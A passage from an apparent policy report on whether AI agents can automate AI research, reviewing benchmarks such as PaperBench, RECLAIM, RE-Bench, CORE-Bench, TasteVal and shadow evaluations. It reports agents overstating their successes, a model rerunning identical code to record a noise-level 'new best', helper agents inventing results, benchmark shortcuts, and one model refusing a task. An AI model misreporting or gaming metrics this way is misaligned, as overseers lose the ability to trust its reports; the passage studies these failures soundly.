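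Even these people earned only 8.9% of the marks for results, against 72.4% for code. So 41.4% is what a good researcher manages in 48 hours, and it should not be treated as the most a person could do. Full marks are not a natural standard either, because Starace and colleagues found that the original papers' code was often incomplete or had bugs.

### What the 93% measures

Alibaba released its Qwen3.8-Max model in August 2026. In its announcement, Alibaba (2026) claimed that the model had reproduced published experiments and devised methods that beat the originals, but gave no PaperBench score. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built the model, reported a score of 93.0% in its technical description, in a row labelled only "PaperBench". According to a footnote, the team used "Code-Dev mode".

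Alongside the full test, Starace and colleagues released Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that skips the run on a fresh machine and marks only the code items. In the worked example, the agent that wrote the code but never ran it would score 35% on the full test and 100% on Code-Dev.

| System | Version | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full | 21.0% | Starace and colleagues |
| o1, in a scaffold that kept it from stopping early | Full | 24.4% | Starace and colleagues |
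| GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Full | 29.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| AiScientist | Full | 33.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| o1, in a scaffold that kept it from stopping early | Code-Dev | 43.4% | Starace and colleagues |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Code-Dev | 64.8% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Code-Dev | 80.3% | Qwen |
| Claude Fable 5 | Code-Dev | 88.8% | Qwen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code-Dev | 90.5% | Qwen |
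| Qwen3.8-Max | Code-Dev | 93.0% | Qwen |

Scores on Code-Dev rose from 43% to 93% in 16 months, which is fast progress at turning a paper into plausible code. The 2026 scores on the full test come from *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which each agent had 24 hours and one chip per paper. The paper's own system, AiScientist, is a team of agents that share notes and results through files. It did best running on GLM-5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. On the three papers that people had attempted for 48 hours, GPT-5.5 averages about 33%, below the human 41.4%, though it had half the time and a different judge.

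GPT-5.5 is a little older than the models in Qwen's table, which would probably score higher on the full test, though it is hard to say by how much. For o1, scores on Code-Dev and the full test correlated only weakly (0.48, where 1 is perfect). The line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's scores would convert 93% on Code-Dev to about 47% on the full test, but that is a long extrapolation from one old model.

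There are other reasons to be careful with the 93%. The original judge was least reliable on code items. Qwen used a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and did not report how often it agrees with human graders. Qwen also ran the comparison in which its own model came first. The authors' code for nearly all 20 papers is online. In 2025 Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for models to have memorised that code, but they expected this to become a problem for later models. Blocking a website does not help if its contents were in the model's training data.

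### Tests that require the right result

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests more narrowly whether an agent can reproduce a paper's main result. It uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. Each paper has one target number, fixed before any agent starts and taken from the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. For one paper, which introduces a way to adapt an image-recognition model, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a standard test. The agent knows the target but has to work out the experimental settings, and it must get close to the target in an experiment that it ran itself. It has a fixed budget of chip time, up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100.

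Unlike in PaperBench, the agent may use anything the authors released. The papers fall into three groups of nearly equal size:

| What the authors released | Papers | Share reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, marks each run. It treats the agent's report as unproven, traces every number back to the experiment that produced it, and can recalculate scores from the saved output. An agent that copies a number from the paper gets zero. Human graders also scored all 396 runs that started, without seeing the auditor's marks. They agreed with the auditor about as well as people agreed with PaperBench's judge (an F1 of 0.82).

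Across four agents and 400 attempts, the auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to sort the runs by what had happened in them:

- In 76 runs the agent carried out the right experiment and got a number too far from the target.
- In 63 it rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures.
- In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file, such as a different version of the model.
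- In 31 it failed before producing any number, in 24 it got stuck installing software, and in 13 it never launched an experiment.
- In 9 it repeated a number that came with the authors' files.

Chance, different hardware or errors in the papers could explain some of the 76 near misses, since nobody has tried the same experiments by hand on the same machines to rule these out. The 63 unchecked rebuilds are easier to blame on the agents. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their chip budget, so lack of computing power was rarely the obstacle.

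The agents also judged their own results poorly. They claimed success in 128 runs, while the auditor confirmed success in 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions but had only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, claimed too few, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. A laboratory that let agents like these decide which findings to trust would scale up some bad ideas and drop some good ones.

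RECLAIM does not show what the best models can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and ran each agent only once per paper. Human replicators also often fail. RECLAIM cites one long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. That rate is probably a fairer standard for the last row of the table than 100%.

Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperBenchX*, tested recent frontier models, but on papers from outside mainstream machine learning. Their 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry and robotics, and most need specialised simulation software. The scoring resembles PaperBench's, with a fresh run and weighted items, but Wu and colleagues also count the tasks on which an agent earns more than 90% of the marks, which they treat as completed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, averaging 59%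 of the marks and completing 13 tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 93% on Code-Dev, averaged 47% and completed 5.

The unfamiliar software makes PaperBenchX a poor guide to machine-learning research in particular. But it does show that a score like the worked example's 80% is realistic. Of the attempts that earned at least 80% of the marks for both setting up and running the experiment, only 17% counted as complete. The rest mostly lost marks for failing to show that the output supported the paper's claim.

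### From replication to research

A high score on the full version of PaperBench, or on RECLAIM, would show that an agent can read a technical description, fill in what the authors left out, write and debug the code, and manage hours of computing without help. Replication covers writing and reviewing code and checking on the runs, which took 9 of the 20 hours of human labour in the invented research cycle. It also covers some of the work of reading the results, which took another 4 hours. It does not cover choosing the idea or deciding whether to scale it up, and the paper supplies most of the experimental design.

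A published result also helps the agent find its own mistakes. If the paper reports a gain of 0.7 points and the agent gets a loss of 0.3, its code probably has a bug, and it can keep looking until its result matches the paper's. A researcher who tries a new idea and gets a loss of 0.3 doesn't know whether the code is broken or the idea is bad. Replication tests hardly test this kind of judgement, because published papers mostly report ideas that worked.

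The choice of papers narrows the tests further. Starace and colleagues excluded from PaperBench any paper that required training across several machines or relied on a closed model such as GPT-4. Frontier laboratories train their main models across thousands of chips, so an agent could do well on PaperBench without having done that kind of engineering.

A low score is not very reassuring either. In PaperBench, agents start from an empty folder, whereas an agent inside a laboratory starts from a working codebase. Having code to start from seems to make a big difference. In RECLAIM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of papers when it had the original code, data and trained model, and 12% when it had no code. Scores also depend on the scaffold. In April 2026, the same month that Chen and colleagues dated their paper, Anthropic published the project in which agents designed all their own experiments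 on weak supervisors. A government that waited for 90% on the full PaperBench could easily miss the point at which agents took over a laboratory's routine experiments.

RECLAIM is the better starting point for a government that wants to use replication as one sign among several, because it counts reproduced claims and its designers can rebuild it each year from papers too new for most models to have memorised. It has no results yet for the frontier models. The 396 runs cost $4,835 in total. The same runs with Claude, GPT and Gemini would cost more, but a government testing institute could probably afford them.

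## Research-engineering tests and how quickly they saturate

A research-engineering test gives an agent a working program and a limited time to improve one measurable result, such as how fast the program runs or how accurate a model becomes, whereas a replication test gives it a published result to aim for. To improve that measurable result, the agent thinks of a change, tries it, reads the score and decides what to try next, so one attempt can contain many small experiment cycles. These cycles are easier than the data-mixture trial because a clear score soon shows whether a change helped.

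In late 2024, human experts given a full working day still narrowly beat the best agents at research-engineering tasks. By November 2026, the best models usually matched or beat the experts. Testers are now short of tasks that are hard enough, which is a problem for any trigger that depends on a test score.

### RE-Bench and the effect of time

METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, in November 2024. The tasks are to:

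- speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, meaning that it trains an existing model further on new material
- speed up a basic calculation on a graphics chip
- repair a model in which METR had scrambled the table that links words to numbers
- use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one
- build a language model without division or exponentials, which standard designs need
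- train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions better
- write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5, another old model, solve programming puzzles.

Seconds and accuracy are not comparable, so METR converted every result to a common scale. The starting program scores 0, and a strong reference solution that METR prepared in advance scores 1. For running times, each halving adds the same amount to the score. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fine-tuning script takes 400 seconds at the start and 100 seconds in the reference solution. The reference solution halves the time twice, so each halving adds 0.5. An agent that reaches 200 seconds scores 0.5, and one that reaches 50 seconds scores 1.5, since scores can exceed 1.

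For the human side of the comparison, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting program in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. How they compared with the agents depended on the time allowed:

| Total time per task | Experts against the best agents |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents scored four times as high |
| 8 hours | Experts were narrowly ahead |
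| 32 hours | Experts scored twice as high |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helps to explain their early lead. They then gained much less from extra time. (The hours are totals across separate attempts, of which METR counted the best. The 32-hour result for people therefore comes from several eight-hour attempts, and one person who spent four days building on the same work might have done better still.)

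In 2024, someone who quoted only the two-hour result could have claimed that agents had overtaken human experts at AI research. The hypothetical data-mixture cycle took 20 hours of human labour, so results at longer time budgets are more relevant to a laboratory's work. A trigger that compares agents with people would have to specify how much time each gets.

### The comparisons of November 2026

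Two years later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks. These tasks differ from RE-Bench's seven, so the study does not repeat the 2024 comparison. But experts no longer lead at this kind of work, where they had been ahead after a day.

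Models do worse when no program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is probably reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and works best when a computer can check for it.

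Designing a useful test takes much of the same judgement as designing an experiment, so this result is more relevant to the whole research cycle than the optimisation scores are. But it may soon be out of date, because METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, after rating models from a year before "clearly below the bar".

METR has also tried comparing models by how much they help people. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a task much like the first one in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from replacing one recent model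 with another, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger. However, the study covered only one task, which had a clear score.

### Two years of records in a public contest

Most tests compare agents with people who work on a problem for a day or less. People have worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, for much longer. Entrants compete to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as they can on eight H100 chips, stopping when it predicts text to a set standard. Each record is a new version of the training code that beats the previous best time.

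METR (2026), in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, examined all 77 training-speed records set from May 2024 to March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR researcher, helped by Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, rated each idea on a scale from "shallow", such as installing a newer version of a software library, to "breakthrough", a new method that other researchers widely adopted.

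Four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent improved how the program reads and writes memory. Another, called Station, found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but recent human records looked much the same, so these four cases cannot show that agents have shallower ideas than people. It is also unclear how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed first, or how much computing power the agents used. METR (2026) added in July that reports of AI contributions to problems like this one favour successes.

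Shallow ideas can add up to a large speed-up. METR attributes a factor of about 21 to shallow and moderate ideas, which leaves only about 1.5 for deeper ones, since speed-ups multiply (21 × 1.5 ≈ 31). This fits Anthropic's view that most progress between major ideas comes from routine work. But a contest on a tiny model probably undervalues deep ideas. A trick that saves two seconds on eight chips may do nothing for a much larger model, whereas Muon, a method for adjusting a model as it learns, began in the speedrun and later helped to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

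If agents were now much better than people at optimisation, public records should be falling faster. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR, 2026) compares the pace of discoveries before and after January 2026. By August, people and AI systems were finding security flaws in software much faster than before and new mathematical results somewhat faster, but there was no dramatic acceleration in optimisations.

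That is consistent with the November comparisons, because matching what an expert does in a day is easier than beating the combined work of 36 people over two years. Some of the models in those comparisons are also newer. METR also points out that laboratories may be making discoveries they do not disclose, and a laboratory has good reason to keep a faster training method secret.

### What companies conclude from their own tests

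Anthropic ran research-engineering tests on its models to help decide whether they had reached AI R&D-4, its old threshold for models that can do an entry-level researcher's job. In its November 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4.5, the company described all of these tests as close to saturation. Yet in February 2026 it placed a stronger model, Opus 4.6, below the threshold. If that judgement was right, a trigger based on the test scores alone would have gone off at least one model too early, but the tests could no longer show whether the judgement was wrong.

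In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for self-improvement. One of the three, Sol, scored over 90% in Qwen's run of the code-only PaperBench. These results can both be right, because OpenAI's High level for self-improvement depends on how much a model helps the company's own researchers, who do much more than turn papers into code. Outsiders could therefore infer little from a very high score on a well-known research test about which side of the threshold Sol was on. They also couldn't tell from the "below High" rating alone how close Sol was to the threshold.

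### What is left to measure once a test is full

In CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, an agent is given the code and data of a published paper and has to get the code running and report a particular result. This is easier than PaperBench, in which the agent has to write the code itself. The hardest version of CORE-Bench has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude Code to reach a near-perfect score on it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) then examined what the test could still measure.

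Nadgir and colleagues first checked the test itself and found 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong answer keys and tasks that nobody could solve. In 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file that the paper's authors had left in the folder, without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. The team corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, which left 39. The new version was saturated from the start, with one agent solving all 39 tasks and several solving 38.

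With only 39 tasks, small differences in score mean little. An agent that solves 38 scores 97.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99.5%, so a government that had set its trigger at 95% could not be sure whether the agent had passed it. Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents on 19 other tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, to check whether they had become good at only one set of subjects. The best agents came close to the maximum score on these tasks too.

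The scaffold made a much bigger difference than the choice among the top agents:

| Model | CORE-Agent scaffold | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. A tester who had tried GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that it could do about half the tasks, when it could do nearly all of them. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds, but its results in those two differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, and it solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds. The models' reasoning settings also varied somewhat between scaffolds.

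GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on a higher reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. For a laboratory that wants to run thousands of such jobs, a fall in cost could matter more than the last few points of accuracy.

To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them afterwards how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was only 32%. None seemed better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The agents in RECLAIM also judged their own work poorly, though overall they claimed too many successes.

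### A trial with people

High scores also don't show how much time an agent saves a person. Nadgir and colleagues tested this in a small randomised trial. Five of them, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person spent up to three hours on each of ten papers, using GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold for five and no generative AI for the other five. The team randomly assigned each person's papers and the condition for each paper.

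Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work after a person started it. Session length probably also understates the labour saved, because a person can do something else while the agent works alone.

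The figure is best treated as rough. The participants were also co-authors of the study and knew when they were using AI. Nobody checked the reproduced results except by comparing them with the original paper. Each paper needed less than 45 minutes of computing, and the machine-learning papers had all won awards, so their code may be tidier than most. A laboratory's private codebase would be harder to work in, though the laboratory's agents would also be newer than GPT-5.4.

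Trials like this are getting harder to run. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR judged that its randomised trial with software developers had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured the effort it took. METR's November pilot avoids the first problem because everyone in it gets an AI model.

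### Why a fixed score makes a poor trigger

If a government had decided in 2024 to act once agents beat human experts at day-long optimisation tasks, that condition would have been met by November 2026 at the latest. At that point, METR's staff had still not seen a model design a test they could use. The score would have been accurate, but optimisation is only one part of research and the part models learned first.

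A trigger can also go off too early because a score exaggerates what agents can do, even in the part of the research cycle being tested. For SWE-bench, which tests bug fixing, a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Shortcuts like those in CORE-Bench also inflate scores. When developers repeatedly adjust a scaffold to do well on one public test, its score can rise faster than its general ability.

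Errors can also delay a trigger. Even an excellent agent cannot get full marks on a test with mistakes in its answer key, and a tester who uses a poor scaffold may never see a score high enough to set off the trigger.

Once a test is saturated, every new model passes it, and the score no longer shows which models are more capable. Estimates that depend on the test also become less precise. For example, measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails, and there may be very few left. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that the organization estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A government with a 24-hour trigger could not have told from that estimate whether the model had reached it.

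Problems like these are part of why CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds existing tests insufficient for measuring the automation of AI research. One advantage of a fixed score is that a company cannot argue about whether it has been reached. It may therefore still be useful for triggering a modest response, such as requiring a closer look at the model, but it is a weak basis for anything as drastic as halting development.

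### Keeping tests useful

Testers can replace old tasks with new ones. This removes known errors and makes memorised answers useless for a while, but it rarely delays saturation for long. In January METR (2026) updated the task suite behind its time-horizon estimates, which had originally included RE-Bench. In its progress report for December to February, METR described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. METR also acknowledged that the change in tasks had slightly changed what it was estimating. If a legal threshold depended on such a suite, an update could shift the threshold without anyone having decided to. Running the same models on the old and new versions would at least show the size of the shift.

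Hidden tasks are less vulnerable to memorisation and tuning than public ones. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and Kelly Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. Such a result is more informative than another score of 97%. But outsiders can't inspect hidden tasks. Carlini, who was not on the CORE-Bench team, found some of that test's grading errors because it was public. A government that relied on hidden tasks would need an independent reviewer with access to them.

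Measuring cost and reliability is cheaper, since the tasks already exist. A threshold could require an agent to solve every task in five runs out of five for less than a set price. Meeting it would be better evidence than one good run that the agent was ready for routine use. But it would not show whether an agent that reliably gets other people's code to run at low cost can also do harder work, such as choosing an experiment.

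Harder and longer tasks would provide the most information, but comparing agents with humans on them takes a lot of expert time. The 71 expert attempts for RE-Bench took up to 568 hours. If each attempt lasted a working month of 160 hours, 71 attempts would take 11,360 hours, or almost six years of full-time work by experts whom frontier laboratories also want to hire. Testers therefore often estimate how long a person would need instead of measuring it, and Cotra notes that METR does this more often for long tasks.

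In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a writer using the name ErnestScribbler calculated that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If that is right, a trigger based on how fast models are improving would be more robust to errors in the human times than one based on the level they have reached.

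Some long tasks can be graded without anyone writing a solution first. In *MirrorCode* (2026), a test from Epoch AI, agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code, and a tester can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. This works for software, but an unanswered research question has no original to compare with.

Public contests also save money, because they already provide human results to compare with an agent's. METR suggests starting an agent from some point in the history of the NanoGPT speedrun and comparing its progress with what people achieved from the same point. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with 19 tasks based on past records. The agent gets the code of one record, with or without hints about the next improvement, and has to reproduce the gain. In 2025 agents struggled even with detailed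 hints. Newer models may have seen the answers in training, since all the records are public. Starting from the latest record largely avoids this problem, because no later code exists to copy. A government institute could repeat the exercise every few months with a large computing budget, which according to METR nobody had publicly tried by April 2026.

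## How a laboratory's own experiments differ, and tests on unpublished questions

An agent that starts from the latest record in the NanoGPT speedrun can't have seen the answer, but it still works on a small program, towards a goal somebody else has set, and gets a score within minutes. An experiment inside a frontier laboratory may offer none of these advantages. To find out how much they matter, several groups have tested agents on questions whose answers nobody had published. Agents did well when a computer could score each attempt and badly when experts had to judge the work, although the best-documented failures came from models their developers have since replaced.

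### Replicating a paper and running an internal experiment

| | Replicating a public paper | Running an internal experiment | Effect on the public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The paper gives it | Nobody knows it, and there may be no effect to find | Overstates readiness |
| Method | A written description, mostly complete | Often a sentence or two from a colleague | Overstates readiness |
| Training data | May include the paper, its code or later work on it | Unlikely to include anything about the experiment | Overstates readiness |
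| Codebase | An empty folder, or the authors' small release | Very large and private, but working | Could do either |
| Computing | Usually one chip for a few days at most | From a few chips to thousands | Could do either |
| Feedback | Minutes or hours | Hours for a small trial, months for the finished model | Overstates readiness |
| Question | The paper's authors chose it | The researcher or team has to choose it | Overstates readiness, unless people go on choosing |

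The most important difference is probably that published questions have known answers. In the invented data-mixture trial, the new mixture scored 0.7 points higher on the reasoning test. If the two mixtures were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. An agent in the laboratory would have no published figure to check the result against, so it would have to decide whether the gain was real and whether finding out was worth more chip time.

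A written method spares the agent much of the design work. If a colleague only suggests trying more code in the training data mixture, the agent has to plan the whole comparison itself. Published papers also leave out details, so a replication test covers some of this planning skill.

Training data give a model an advantage of unknown size on published research, because they can include the paper, its code, or later work showing which of the paper's claims held up. The model lacks this advantage on a laboratory's recent internal experiments, although a company could reduce the difference by training a model on its own code and records.

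It is less clear whether a laboratory's codebase makes the work easier or harder for an agent. Finding the right twenty lines is more difficult than in a small public release, but the laboratory's code already loads the data, launches the runs and scores the models. More computing power can also help or hurt. An agent with plenty of chips can try many versions of an idea at once, which the public tests don't allow, but it can also waste far more. One lost hour on 5,000 chips uses as much chip time as 52 full budgets in RECLAIM, the test that allows up to 96 hours per paper.

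The delay before a laboratory learns what it wants to know is easy to overlook. The data-mixture team has its curves by the next afternoon, but they are only a proxy for whether the full-size model will be better. In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, for example, the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

A replication test supplies the research question, so it doesn't measure whether an agent can choose one. This matters little if the milestone is completing a cycle that begins when a person hands over a question, but it matters more if the milestone is replacing a research staff, because choosing questions is the most senior part of that job.

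### The case that internal work suits agents better

Most of these differences make the public tests look too optimistic, but a laboratory's setup could also help an agent, because the laboratory has spent years making its experiments easy to run and score. Anthropic, for example, tracks its models' general ability with hundreds of tests, most of them internal. A laboratory also has tools for launching runs, records of past experiments, and far more computing power than an academic tester can afford. An agent that struggles when given only an empty folder and one chip might do well there.

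Some results from the companies support this view. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure came with automatic tests, so the agents could see whether a change had worked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it said that one of the models, Sol, had helped with the later stages of training a smaller one, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the models does not mention this contribution.

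The disagreement is about how much of frontier research consists of improving numbers a laboratory already measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. The share could be large if Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks.

Even when the metric is automatic and feedback is quick, somebody has to notice when an improved number doesn't mean anything. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, describes an example. An employee asked the model to make a program faster. After the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It noted a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds and recorded a "new best" of 7.473, but the difference was only noise.

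### Unpublished questions with a clear score

An agent can find a question easy even when the answer is not in its training data. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the summary of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. The problems are difficult, but each has a definite answer, and a physicist has already worked out exactly what to ask.

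Anthropic's system card describes an outside test that was closer to research. An early version of Mythos Preview had to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning task. It found four, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Nobody had tried the full task by hand, but people's attempts at a simplified version suggested that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the insights that the model found.

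Mythos Preview missed the fifth insight and did not complete the task. The card attributes this to a shortage of time and to the model's poor judgement of its own ideas, too little testing of hypotheses, and overconfident conclusions. Because the time limit allowed only a few experiments, Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound. But it also warns that this task may be especially easy to automate, since it has a clear goal and fast feedback and needs little outside code. A count out of five on a single task also depends heavily on how its designers divided up the insights. The result is decent evidence that the model could do several days of real research on a well-defined problem, but weak evidence of broader research ability.

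In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it codes. Both had worked on PaperBench. They wrote eight private tasks in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test plays a researcher who can only describe experiments and read reports. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100, for up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to play the same role with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard to beat.

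The main measure compares how much chip time models and experts need to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. If anything, the comparison understates the models' performance, because it sets a model's average run against the best human attempt.

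This matters for the speed of research as well as for who does it. In the invented cycle, 22 hours of chip time remained after AI removed all the labour and the waiting for people. A researcher who chooses experiments twice as well would need about half the chip time to reach the same result over a series of cycles.

These results warrant caution. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true advantage could be slight. The figure is based on seven tasks because the model refused one. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores have not risen any faster. Newer models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good result. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the research problems themselves and deliberately made the tasks easy to check and quick to score.

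### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without giving them a score to work toward, in what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a finished but unpublished study and writes a paper, which the study's authors grade as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues used two studies submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

The Personas study examined whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable habits of behaviour, into separate traits, measure them, and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The team included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute.

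TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and it can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples it has been given. The TabPFN study, led by a researcher at the University of Toronto, required an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell and stay silent when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to use some feature of TabPFN that older kinds of model lack.

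The authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution and helped set budgets they thought sufficient. In both main runs the agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for renting chips, its own computer, and access to the open web. It could delegate work to other agents, check its remaining time and money at any moment, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

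Both graders rejected the papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, used hundreds of hours of chip time and ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the fault. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

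The agents also started with sensible ideas, several of which the original researchers recognised as similar to their own early approaches. They reported their results honestly and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The main agent caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misrepresented a result. The Personas agent found that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harm, did not make it misbehave more widely, a result its grader considered potentially significant.

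The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on data whose changes were mostly artificial. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never tried a fundamentally different solution and instead wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside TabPFN could not produce a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

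The Personas agent dropped its alternatives even sooner. It had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but after encouraging results from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Its main claim then failed an early test, and it reported a negative result instead.

Both agents had the tools to give the question to a fresh helper with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

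The agents also used their resources oddly. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both forgot instructions as the days went by. They did not follow the rules on how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

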